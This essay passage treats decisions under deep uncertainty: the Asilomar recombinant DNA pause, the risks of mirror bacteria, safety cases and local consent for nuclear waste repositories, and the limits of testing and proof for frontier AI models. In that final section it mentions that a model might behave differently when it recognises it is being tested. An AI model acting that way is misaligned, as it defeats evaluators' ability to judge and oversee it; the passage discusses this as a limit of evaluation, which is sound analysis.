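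Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH ran the most direct test. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. No mouse became infected. In a companion experiment, DNA carrying two copies of the virus's genes end to end did infect some mice after injection, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics saw that as evidence of a new route of infection. Supporters thought a danger much smaller than the natural virus did not justify special rules.

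Supporters had the better argument about K-12, because the test used a virus chosen to cause harm if harm was possible. The test also gave an answer within weeks, because researchers could check the mice for infection instead of waiting for tumours, which the virus could not cause without infecting them. But the result provided little evidence about dangerous germs or toxin genes, and the NIH continued to restrict work with those.

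The NIH held an open meeting in December 1977 to consider looser rules, and *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) described an overflow crowd. New guidelines took effect in January 1979, and after further changes most routine experiments were exempt by the early 1980s. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the research. The pause and the strict early rules allowed time for experiments that changed the decision, which is the source of quasi-option value.

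### Objections to Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and scientists alone had lifted it. Most of the people who judged the risk wanted to do the research themselves. This conflict of interest matters more for the decision to resume than for the decision to stop, since the signatories of 1974 were acting against their own immediate interest. In the scientists' defense, reporters attended Asilomar and a government agency wrote the binding rules after a public hearing, though that agency was also the main funder of the research. Cambridge addressed Kennedy's complaint better, but only within the city.

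The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg later explained that they had only a few days and an urgent question about laboratory safety. A wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement. The agreement on safe laboratory practice offered no protection against people who wanted to do harm. Governments could deal with biological weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them and came into force the month after the conference. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs.

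Commercial use also got little attention. The Asilomar statement warned of "serious problems" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but left them for later. From 1977, Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA and passed none, so the NIH guidelines remained voluntary for American companies outside places like Cambridge.

Other critics thought the rules were too strict. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole episode as a mistake. The rules delayed researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a military laboratory in England with the highest level of containment, and the experiment failed. That summer Genentech, a small Californian company, and its academic partners got bacteria to make human insulin from genes they had built chemically, which were less restricted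 under the rules. Patients therefore still got insulin, and Asilomar's defenders can say that a delay of months or a few years was a small sacrifice when nobody knew how large the danger was.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, told Harvard Magazine in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that limits on the research had backfired because a lack of federal money sent the work to biotechnology companies. His other example, President George W. Bush's later restrictions on stem cell research, fits this argument better, since the NIH kept funding recombinant DNA work under its guidelines in the 1970s. But he was right that rules attached to public funding don't bind private laboratories, and the same gap now exists for mirror life.

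### Mirror molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like a left and a right hand, can't be rotated to match. Living things almost always use only one form of each. They build DNA from right-handed parts and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Its parts should fit each other as well as an ordinary bacterium's do, but many would not fit the molecules of other living things.

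This misfit makes mirror molecules useful as drugs. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so they can last longer. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that dialysis patients already take etelcalcetide, a drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Drug molecules cannot reproduce, so a mistake with one does not spread.

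A mirror bacterium could reproduce, and other organisms might have difficulty stopping it. Immune systems recognise many invaders by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins were hard to cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify a threat, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and some microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

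### The warning of 2024

Biologists warned of this danger as early as 1992, but for a long time the warnings did not deter others. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria became one of their leading ideas. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the foundation awarded two grants that year, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began paying the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks that included mirror life.

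In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), accompanied by a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that making one was at least a decade away. Most of them had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Their change of mind therefore carries some weight, though it doesn't make their predictions about ecosystems more certain.

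They also explained why the Asilomar solution would not be enough. A mirror bacterium made to depend on a nutrient that nature does not supply, like Curtiss's strain of *E. coli*, could escape that dependence through evolution or human error, and someone who had the crippled version could remove its safeguards fairly easily. In the earlier calculation, ten surviving cells of a feeble strain with one extra gene were tolerable because they would probably soon die out, but ten cells of a mirror strain that had lost its safeguards could start a permanent population. Countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics might protect some people or crops, but nobody could spread them over the whole planet.

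Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended against permitting research aimed at making mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like Joseph Aub's rule for leaded petrol, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. If nobody can supply that proof, the loss will probably be small, because chemists can make the useful molecules without mirror bacteria.

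### Doubts about the danger

In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for it. He also doubted that it was useful to raise an alarm so long before the technology exists.

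The two sides are looking at different parts of the same sum. A population of bacteria grows if its cells divide faster than they die:

net growth = growth from usable food − deaths from predators, viruses and other causes.

Ellington's argument is about how fast a mirror bacterium would grow, while the warning is mainly about how fast it would lose cells. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an ordinary soil bacterium grows by 50 per cent a day and loses as many cells as it gains. A mirror version that found only enough food to grow by 10 per cent a day would still spread if it lost 5 per cent a day, and its numbers would double about every two weeks. If it could hardly feed itself, it would die out even without enemies. Adamala and colleagues think that many environments contain enough food that has no handedness, but nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium.

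*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but describes the evidence that it could evade immune defences as less certain. Immune systems use certain sugars to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and some of these sugars vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may detect mirror forms better than people fear.

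The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit advised by eleven of the scientists behind the warning. The speakers disagreed about the threat, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists among their points a lack of significant evidence for judging it. One speaker thought it premature even to choose measures for reducing the risk.

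### Learning without making one

Martin and Rowe could test what they feared by putting it into a mouse. A similar test of a mirror bacterium would require someone to make one first. A sealed laboratory might contain that first organism, but making it would also show that it can be done and how. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They think rules that adapt to new evidence offer little protection here, because there would be few reliable early warnings. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit has the same weakness, since it depends on learning something useful at a small scale.

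Researchers can still investigate some questions safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins and sugars, which cannot reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that such checks should not be hard, and his centre has drawn up a list of them. A strong immune response would remove part of the case for a ban, while a weak one would support the warning. Neither result would show whether a whole mirror bacterium could compete in soil or seawater, and The Straits Times is probably right that nobody can confirm some of the ecological predictions without creating the organism.

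Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, wants this research done first, perhaps followed by policies that slow or block attempts to make mirror bacteria without restricting other useful work. That order is reasonable while the capability is still distant, but the timing is uncertain. Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genes, grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that an AI system more powerful than today's could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium.

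### Where the moratorium stands

There is no binding worldwide ban on making mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. The United States went furthest in July 2026, when it classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. Scientists and officials discussed further steps in Singapore in late September.

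Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. This restraint has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, whereas in 1974 researchers gave up experiments they could have done the following week. The American rule, like the NIH guidelines of 1976, also does not cover most privately funded work.

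Scientists disagree most about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror life. Fady considers it uncontroversial to ban work that leads there directly. A mirror ribosome is harder to judge. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror one could make mirror proteins for drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, doubts parts of the warning and objects to a broad moratorium.

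The warning proposed preventing anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins, a step short of creating an organism, but it proposed no new limits on most work with mirror molecules. Ellington, who had called the alarm premature in 2024, suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Other speakers expected large technical obstacles between a ribosome and a living cell. If they are right, banning the ribosome would give up useful research for little extra safety. But if the remaining steps are easy, a ban covering only the complete cell would leave very little time to enforce it.

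## Burying nuclear waste: safety claims for a million years and local consent

Countries with nuclear power already have spent fuel, unlike biologists, who can still decide never to make a mirror bacterium. Reactors discharge uranium fuel after a few years of use, and it takes about 100,000 years to become no more radioactive than the ore it came from. Finland keeps its spent fuel in interim storage at the power plants, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

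The usual long-term plan for nuclear waste is to bury it in a geological repository, a set of deep tunnels that is then sealed and left. Its designers have to make safety claims about a period longer than our species has existed. A town that agrees to host a repository accepts a risk on behalf of people who will live there thousands of generations from now.

### From the canister to a future person's drinking water

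Sweden and Finland use the same basic design, called KBS-3. Workers seal the fuel in a canister with an iron insert and a copper shell, place it in a hole in the bedrock and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. The copper keeps water off the fuel. If the copper fails, the clay and rock slow whatever escapes. An official of STUK, the Finnish radiation regulator, stresses in the agency's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) that safety does not depend on any single structure or material.

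To test that claim, analysts first write scenarios for how the barriers might fail. Sulphide in the groundwater could corrode the copper, an earthquake could shear a canister, meltwater from an ice age could wash away the clay, or someone could drill into the tunnels without knowing what they contain. They then estimate how likely each scenario is and when it might happen.

They then calculate how much of the escaped material would reach the surface. Groundwater carries it through cracks in the rock, but many substances stick to clay and rock on the way and decay as they go. If the water takes *t* years, a substance moves *R* times more slowly than the water, and its half-life is *T*, the fraction that arrives is

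(1/2)<sup>*Rt* / *T*</sup>.

Suppose groundwater takes 1,000 years to travel from the repository to the surface. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, and if the rock slows it a thousandfold, the trip takes a million years and less than a trillionth of the plutonium arrives. Iodine-129 hardly sticks to rock and has a half-life of about 16 million years, so practically all of it arrives. The calculated dose can therefore depend more on iodine than on plutonium.

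The dose also depends on who receives it. For Yucca Mountain, the proposed American repository in Nevada, regulators defined this person as someone who lives about 18 kilometres away above the most contaminated groundwater, eats like the people who live there now, and drinks two litres of well water a day. They also assumed that wells there pump about 3.7 billion litres a year, which dilutes the contamination. Halving the assumed pumping would have doubled the calculated dose.

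Finally, analysts compare the result with a legal limit. Sweden limits the risk that a person in the most exposed group will suffer serious harm to one in a million per year:

annual risk = sum over scenarios of (probability × dose in sieverts × 0.073).

The assumed chance of serious harm is 0.073 per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. A dose that is certain to occur must therefore stay below 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.073 sieverts a year, or about 0.014 millisieverts. That is less than 1 per cent of what an average person receives from natural sources.

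Some of the inputs to this calculation are much easier to measure than others.

| Input | What people can measure now | What they have to extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| Canister | Corrosion in tests lasting years or decades | Corrosion over as much as a million years |
| Clay | Swelling and water flow in laboratory and underground trials | Its condition after ice ages and changes in groundwater |
| Rock | Fractures in boreholes and tunnels, age and chemistry of the water | Fractures between the boreholes, future water flow |
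| Earthquakes and climate | Past earthquakes, faults, traces of earlier ice ages | When the next ones will come and how severe they will be |
| People | Present diets, wells and drilling | Where people will live, what they will drink and whether they will drill |

Estimates of how long a waste canister will last extrapolate far beyond the tests they are based on. At Yucca Mountain, the canister's outer shell was to be a nickel alloy about 25 millimetres thick. In five-year tests, the alloy corroded by less than 10 nanometres a year. At 10 nanometres a year, the shell would last 2.5 million years, but the tests would have removed only 50 nanometres, about 200 atoms deep. The tests could not show whether a different kind of corrosion would start after 5,000 years.

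Some natural evidence covers longer periods. Lumps of metallic copper have survived in rock for many millions of years, which is encouraging for KBS-3. But geologists can find only the copper that survived, so this evidence has the same weakness as the argument from the Earth's survival in the collider debate.

### Yucca Mountain's two time limits

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only site the government would study for burying spent nuclear fuel. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences advised against ending the safety standard at 10,000 years. It found no scientific basis for that cutoff, since the highest doses might come much later, and judged the geology stable enough for an assessment covering about a million years. The EPA still adopted the cutoff in 2001, limiting the radiation dose to 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years after closure.

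The EPA replied that uncertainty grows with time and that it already used 10,000 years for other repositories. In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the time limit in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*. Congress had ordered the EPA to follow the academy's findings, and the judges ruled that it had not done so. They did not decide how long a repository has to be safe.

In 2008 the EPA kept the limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 1 millisievert a year from then until a million years. The Department of Energy, which applied for a licence that June, calculated a highest average dose of about 0.02 millisieverts a year, one-fiftieth of the later limit. Extending the standard closed a gap, because a repository could have met the old one even if its canisters failed in year 10,001. But the later limit allows people in the far future almost seven times the dose allowed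 in the first 10,000 years. The EPA argued that the higher limit was still within the range of natural radiation and that predictions become less certain over longer periods.

Nevada never consented. Its governor formally objected in 2002, but Congress overrode him by a majority vote in each house. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, Congress stopped funding the work, and the regulator suspended its review in 2011.

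In 2013 a court ordered the regulator to resume its review. The regulator's staff found that the design met the long-term safety requirements, but they did not recommend permission to build, partly because the government lacked the necessary rights to land and water. By then the country had spent about $15 billion. Nevada had filed more than 200 technical and legal objections, but the hearing that would have tested them never took place.

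### Sweden's dispute over copper

In 2011 the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), owned by the nuclear industry, applied to build a KBS-3 repository at Forsmark on the Baltic coast. It planned to bury about 12,000 tonnes of waste in 6,000 canisters, about 470 metres down. The main dispute was over each canister's copper shell, which is 50 millimetres thick. To last a million years, the shell can lose no more than 50 nanometres a year on average at any point.

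According to textbook chemistry, copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water. In 1986, Gunnar Hultquist of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported that it does react, giving off hydrogen, and he and his colleagues later argued that the canisters could fail far too early. When others tried to repeat the result, a test for the regulator also detected hydrogen, but SKB-funded experiments at Uppsala University found no sign of continuing corrosion. Groundwater also contains sulphide, which corrodes copper whether or not Hultquist was right about pure water.

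Two bodies reviewed the application in parallel, under different laws, and both reported to the government on 23 January 2018. The radiation regulator, SSM, recommended a licence in its *Yttrande över ansökningar om tillstånd till anläggningar för slutligt omhändertagande* (2018). The Land and Environment Court (2018) found the project permissible only if SKB supplied more evidence that the canisters would last.

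The court was not generally hostile. It approved the site, found the uncertainties about the clay and rock small, and called SKB's investigation thorough. Its objections concerned five processes:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pits caused by sulphide
- cracks caused by sulphide in metal under stress
- hydrogen making the metal brittle
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and brittleness.

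The court was also concerned that a "sauna effect" might make the pits and cracks worse. SKB's calculations left a wide margin below the legal limit, so the court was willing to accept some extra uncertainty. But it judged that these five uncertainties together were too large and that SKB's analysis had not fully accounted for them.

The court already knew that the regulator, SSM, disagreed, because SSM had supported the project in its *Yttrande över ansökan från Svensk Kärnbränslehantering AB om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken* (2016). They disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. SSM asked whether the design could be developed to meet the rules, and it proposed to approve three further safety reports, one each before construction, trial operation and routine operation. The court asked whether SKB had already shown that the repository would be safe, and said the Environmental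 Code did not allow it to consider research done after the government's decision.

SSM's approach makes sense because digging a tunnel is far easier to reverse than burying fuel in it, and SKB would still need approval before it buried any. The court's approach guards against entrenchment, because once SKB had spent billions of kronor and many years on construction, a regulator would find it harder to reject the canister than the court did in 2018.

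SKB and three environmental groups also described the court's opinion differently, though both descriptions were accurate. SKB's *Information för konsulter* (2018) stressed that the court had not rejected the application and wanted more information. Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG stressed that the court had made the evidence a requirement for approval.

In 2019 SKB submitted its answer, *Komplettering och yttrande*, in which it calculated that the dose would stay below the legal limit even with the disputed processes included. That year it also dug up copper that had spent twenty years in heated clay at its underground laboratory. SKB attributed the corrosion mostly to oxygen trapped at the start, while critics thought the pits in the copper supported their case.

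SSM kept to its recommendation, and the government approved the repository in January 2022. On 24 October 2024 the same environmental court granted the permit with its detailed conditions (Mark- och miljödomstolen, 2024, in Swedish). SKB began work on the surface in January 2025 and hopes to bury the first canisters in the late 2030s.

### The municipality's veto

The local council had to agree before the government could approve the repository. According to SSM's *Talarmanus* (2017), the regulator's speaking notes for the court hearing, the municipality accepts or rejects the project and then the government decides. This right to refuse had already shaped the search for a site. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further investigation in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. It later concentrated on Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both had nuclear power plants. In 2009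 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, for its dry rock with few fractures.

Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020 without assessing copper corrosion itself. According to the council papers, Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista* (2020), the municipality relied on SSM's expertise for long-term safety. That was sensible for a municipality of about 22,000 people, but it means the vote was not a second technical review, and the council's consent was only as well informed as the regulator's judgement.

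The municipality had more influence over who would be responsible for the repository. The court had found no evidence that SKB would have the money to deal with problems hundreds or thousands of years after closure, and Östhammar refused to take ultimate responsibility. In June 2020, four months before the councillors voted, parliament changed the law to clarify that ultimate responsibility lies with the state.

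Both councils also had a financial reason to stay in the process. In 2009 the nuclear industry had promised the two municipalities up to 2 billion kronor in local investment, with three quarters going to the one it did not choose. This split made it harder to call the payments a bribe for accepting the waste.

### Finland's Onkalo in late 2026

Finland acted sooner and has gone further. The municipality of Eurajoki, which also had a veto, approved the site by 20 votes to 7 in 2000, and parliament approved it by 159 to 3 the next year. The government granted an operating licence for the repository, called Onkalo, on 22 October 2026. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that the licence came 22 years after construction began.

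The licence allows Posiva, the company that built Onkalo, to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel in about 3,300 canisters. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva must still finish testing and pass another inspection by STUK, the Finnish regulator, before any fuel can go in. In August, Posiva's chief executive hoped to be ready by the end of the year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). The company gave no detailed schedule after receiving the licence.

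In late August, Posiva drilled the first hole meant for a fuel canister. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that the hole is 8.4 metres deep and the rock is 1.9 billion years old.

STUK's review took much longer than planned. The economy ministry first wanted an opinion by the end of 2023, but Posiva changed parts of the design during the review, including the type of clay. In December 2025, STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* still listed the new clay's long-term performance among the unresolved issues. Eight months later, the regulator found that Onkalo met the safety requirements. By then, STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. STUK could let the deadline pass because Posiva could not have received a licence without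 its positive safety opinion.

Posiva must give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case within ten years. At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, it could bury up to 600 by then. It applied for a licence until the end of 2070, but burial is expected to continue until the 2120s, so later governments will probably have to decide whether to continue it. TEM (2026), the economy ministry, says that the nuclear companies pay for disposal and have contributed to a state fund for nuclear waste since 1988. Responsibility for the fuel passes to the state once the repository closes.

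### The 2014 release in New Mexico

Onkalo will be the first deep repository for spent fuel, but the United States has buried another kind of nuclear waste since 1999. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico takes waste from the weapons programme that is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. Its tunnels lie about 655 metres down in a bed of salt, which slowly closes around the waste. In its long-term assessment, which covers 10,000 years after closure, the main danger is that someone drilling for oil or gas will break into the repository.

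On 14 February 2014, a drum of waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it about two months earlier with nitrate salts and cat litter, which was there to soak up liquid. The litter should have been clay, but the laboratory's written procedure called for an organic one, apparently because of a clerical error, and the workers used a brand made from wheat. The wheat acted as fuel and the nitrates supplied oxygen, so the mixture heated up until the drum failed. Some plutonium and americium reached the surface through leaks in the ventilation system. More than twenty workers showed slight contamination, and the public received only tiny doses. The plant stayed closed for almost three years.

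The 10,000-year assessment dealt with the period after closure and assumed that the drums contained what the rules allowed, so the accident did not disprove it. WIPP's operators relied on Los Alamos to keep reactive mixtures out, and the laboratory had packed hundreds of other drums with the same litter. A repository stays open for decades while people fill it, and a packing error during that time can cause a release long before corrosion does. Such an error can also change what the repository contains at closure, when the long-term calculation begins.

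### South Australia's citizens' jury

In May 2016 a royal commission recommended that South Australia consider storing and burying spent fuel from other countries. It estimated that the business could earn the state more than A$100 billion after costs over 120 years. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, put the question to citizens' juries. The first, with about 50 members, chose issues for public discussion. The second, with about 350, had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea.

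The organisers sent invitations to randomly chosen addresses, then selected jurors from those who replied to match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and place of residence. The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November. About two thirds of its members opposed the idea under any circumstances, and the rest would have continued with it under some conditions.

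The majority objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. Many in those communities remembered the British nuclear tests that contaminated their land at Maralinga in the 1950s and 1960s. The majority also found the income estimate too speculative, because no market for burying foreign fuel existed, and did not trust the government to manage the project. They were also concerned about safety, but better corrosion tests would not have answered their other objections.

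Critics said that the jury was too large and had too little time. With eight hours of discussion a day in a single room, each of the 350 jurors would have had about eight minutes to speak in total. Small groups eased that problem but made it harder for everyone to hear the same evidence. Supporters of the plan complained that opponents had too much influence over the choice of witnesses. Opponents complained that the question assumed the plan was an opportunity, and that some consultants behind the income estimate had links to a group promoting international repositories.

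People who felt strongly about nuclear waste were more likely to accept the invitation, so the jury may have differed from the public in ways that matching by age and sex could not correct. The exact two-thirds figure is therefore an unreliable measure of public opinion. The jurors' reasons still deserved an answer, particularly the lack of Aboriginal consent, which mattered regardless of how many jurors mentioned it.

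The verdict was advisory. Weatherill at first suggested a referendum and a veto for the affected Aboriginal community, but the opposition party had withdrawn its support, and he dropped the plan in 2017. The jurors were deciding whether to begin a process run by a government most of them did not trust. Unlike Östhammar's councillors, they had no proposed site, design or regulator's report to consider.

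### Keeping the waste within reach

Engineers can make the decision to bury waste less final by designing a repository so that people can take the waste out again, which is called retrievability. They can use strong canisters, keep records and leave tunnels open for longer. American rules require that fuel remain removable for at least 50 years after burial begins. French law requires at least a century of reversibility, during which later generations can change or stop the project.

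Without such planning, recovery can be extremely difficult. Between 1967 and 1978, West Germany put about 126,000 drums of less radioactive waste into an old salt mine called Asse. Groundwater has leaked into the mine since 1988, and the government has decided to remove the drums. Removal will cost billions of euros and will not begin before the 2030s. KBS-3 canisters would be easier to recover. In 2006 SKB freed a full-size test canister at its underground laboratory, using salt water to wash away the clay.

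Keeping waste retrievable also has drawbacks. Open tunnels need pumps, ventilation, repairs and guards. The tunnels also let in oxygen, which corrodes copper, and make the plutonium in spent fuel easier to steal. If a war or an economic collapse drives the staff away, an open repository may be more dangerous than a sealed one.

The benefit of keeping the tunnels open depends on what people can learn in that time. A century is long enough to discover a packing error like the one at WIPP, a batch of poor welds or clay that does not swell as expected. It is also long enough for someone to invent a use for the fuel. But it is too short to see whether copper lasts 100,000 years. After closure, people could still dig down to the waste, at much greater expense, if they knew where it was and had noticed that something was wrong.

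### When a veto leaves waste at the surface

The main argument against local vetoes is that when a community refuses a repository, the waste stays somewhere else. The United States has more than 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel at over 70 sites, and taxpayers have paid power companies more than $10 billion because the government did not collect the fuel as promised. The communities around those sites agreed to host power plants, mostly on the understanding that the fuel would be removed. One community's veto can therefore impose a risk on another that has no veto. In Sweden, for example, Östhammar could have refused a repository for fuel that was stored in pools in Oskarshamn.

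Surface storage is fairly safe while someone looks after it. Suppose that workers must replace the containers every century, and that each century has a 99 per cent chance of having a society able and willing to do so. A delay of one century then carries a 1 per cent risk of failure. Over 10,000 years, the chance that all hundred generations of containers get replaced in time is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37 per cent.

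These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a refusal does little harm if the government then looks elsewhere, while a permanent deadlock could be far more dangerous than a well-built repository.

Local vetoes have not caused permanent deadlock so far. Sweden and Finland gave municipalities a veto and have approved repositories for spent fuel, while the United States overrode Nevada's objection and has none. This is weak evidence that vetoes help, because the Nordic municipalities already had nuclear plants, jobs that depended on them and considerable trust in the regulator. But a veto changes how a developer behaves. SKB, the Swedish developer, had to keep two councils willing to talk to it for years, whereas the US Department of Energy needed only the support of Congress and lost its project when politics in Washington changed.

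Deciding who counts as local is also difficult. In January 2013, two English borough councils voted to continue the search for a repository in their area. Cumbria County Council, which covered both boroughs, voted to stop, and the search ended. A neighbouring town may share the same groundwater but have no vote, and nobody can consult the people who will drink that water in 50,000 years.

The limits on Sweden's municipal veto address part of this objection. The government may override a municipality if a nuclear waste repository is exceptionally important to the country. It may not do so if another site is more suitable, or if a municipality with a suitable site would probably accept the repository. The government did not have to use this power at Forsmark because the municipality, Östhammar, agreed.

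## What tests and proofs can establish about a frontier AI model

Regulators can judge a nuclear waste repository by the radiation dose it would give someone, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risks of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer may want to claim that the model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, that it refuses dangerous requests, or that it has no hidden aim. Developers can test the model's behaviour, prove statements about software, or examine the calculations inside the model. This evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

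### How far clean tests go

Tests are good at showing that a model can do something, because one success is enough. It is harder to show that a model will not do something. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and testers see no failures in *n* independent trials. As with the 134 men who had used leaded petrol, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident, testers rule out every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

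(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 30,000 trials can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. If people then use the model ten million times, it could still fail about 1,000 times. There may be no failures, but the tests cannot show that. A developer could probably accept 1,000 rude answers, but not 1,000 useful answers to people who want to make a weapon.

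Two papers published in 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software, for which regulators wanted a failure rate of about one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote. Butler and Finelli replied that separate programmers had made related mistakes in experiments, so engineers would need to know how often the versions fail together, which they could not measure either.

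Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If testers begin with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours with probability

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, then on that evidence alone it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Expecting it to last a million hours requires other evidence, such as a proof or long experience with similar systems.

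AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft engineers could, but their trials are often not independent. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and make 100 variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 per cent, so ten million uses could include as many as 100,000 failures.

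The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of later use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Hostile users increase the mismatch because they look for the one prompt in 10,000 that works and then share it. More tests of the same kind also wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

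### What a proof covers

A proof avoids the rule of three because it covers every case. The best-known example in software is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia reported a computer-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. They listed their assumptions, including that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they should not have been able to access. The proof remained valid, but it gave no protection against Meltdown on the affected processors.

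Mathematicians can also prove properties of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, did this for networks of 300 artificial neurons each, designed to help drones avoid collisions. The method could prove, for example, how a network would respond to any distant and much slower aircraft. One obstacle to doing the same for frontier models is that they are vastly larger. Another is that a proof needs a mathematical definition of the behavior in question. Aviation engineers could specify the correct response to a distant aircraft in numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of deceiving a user.

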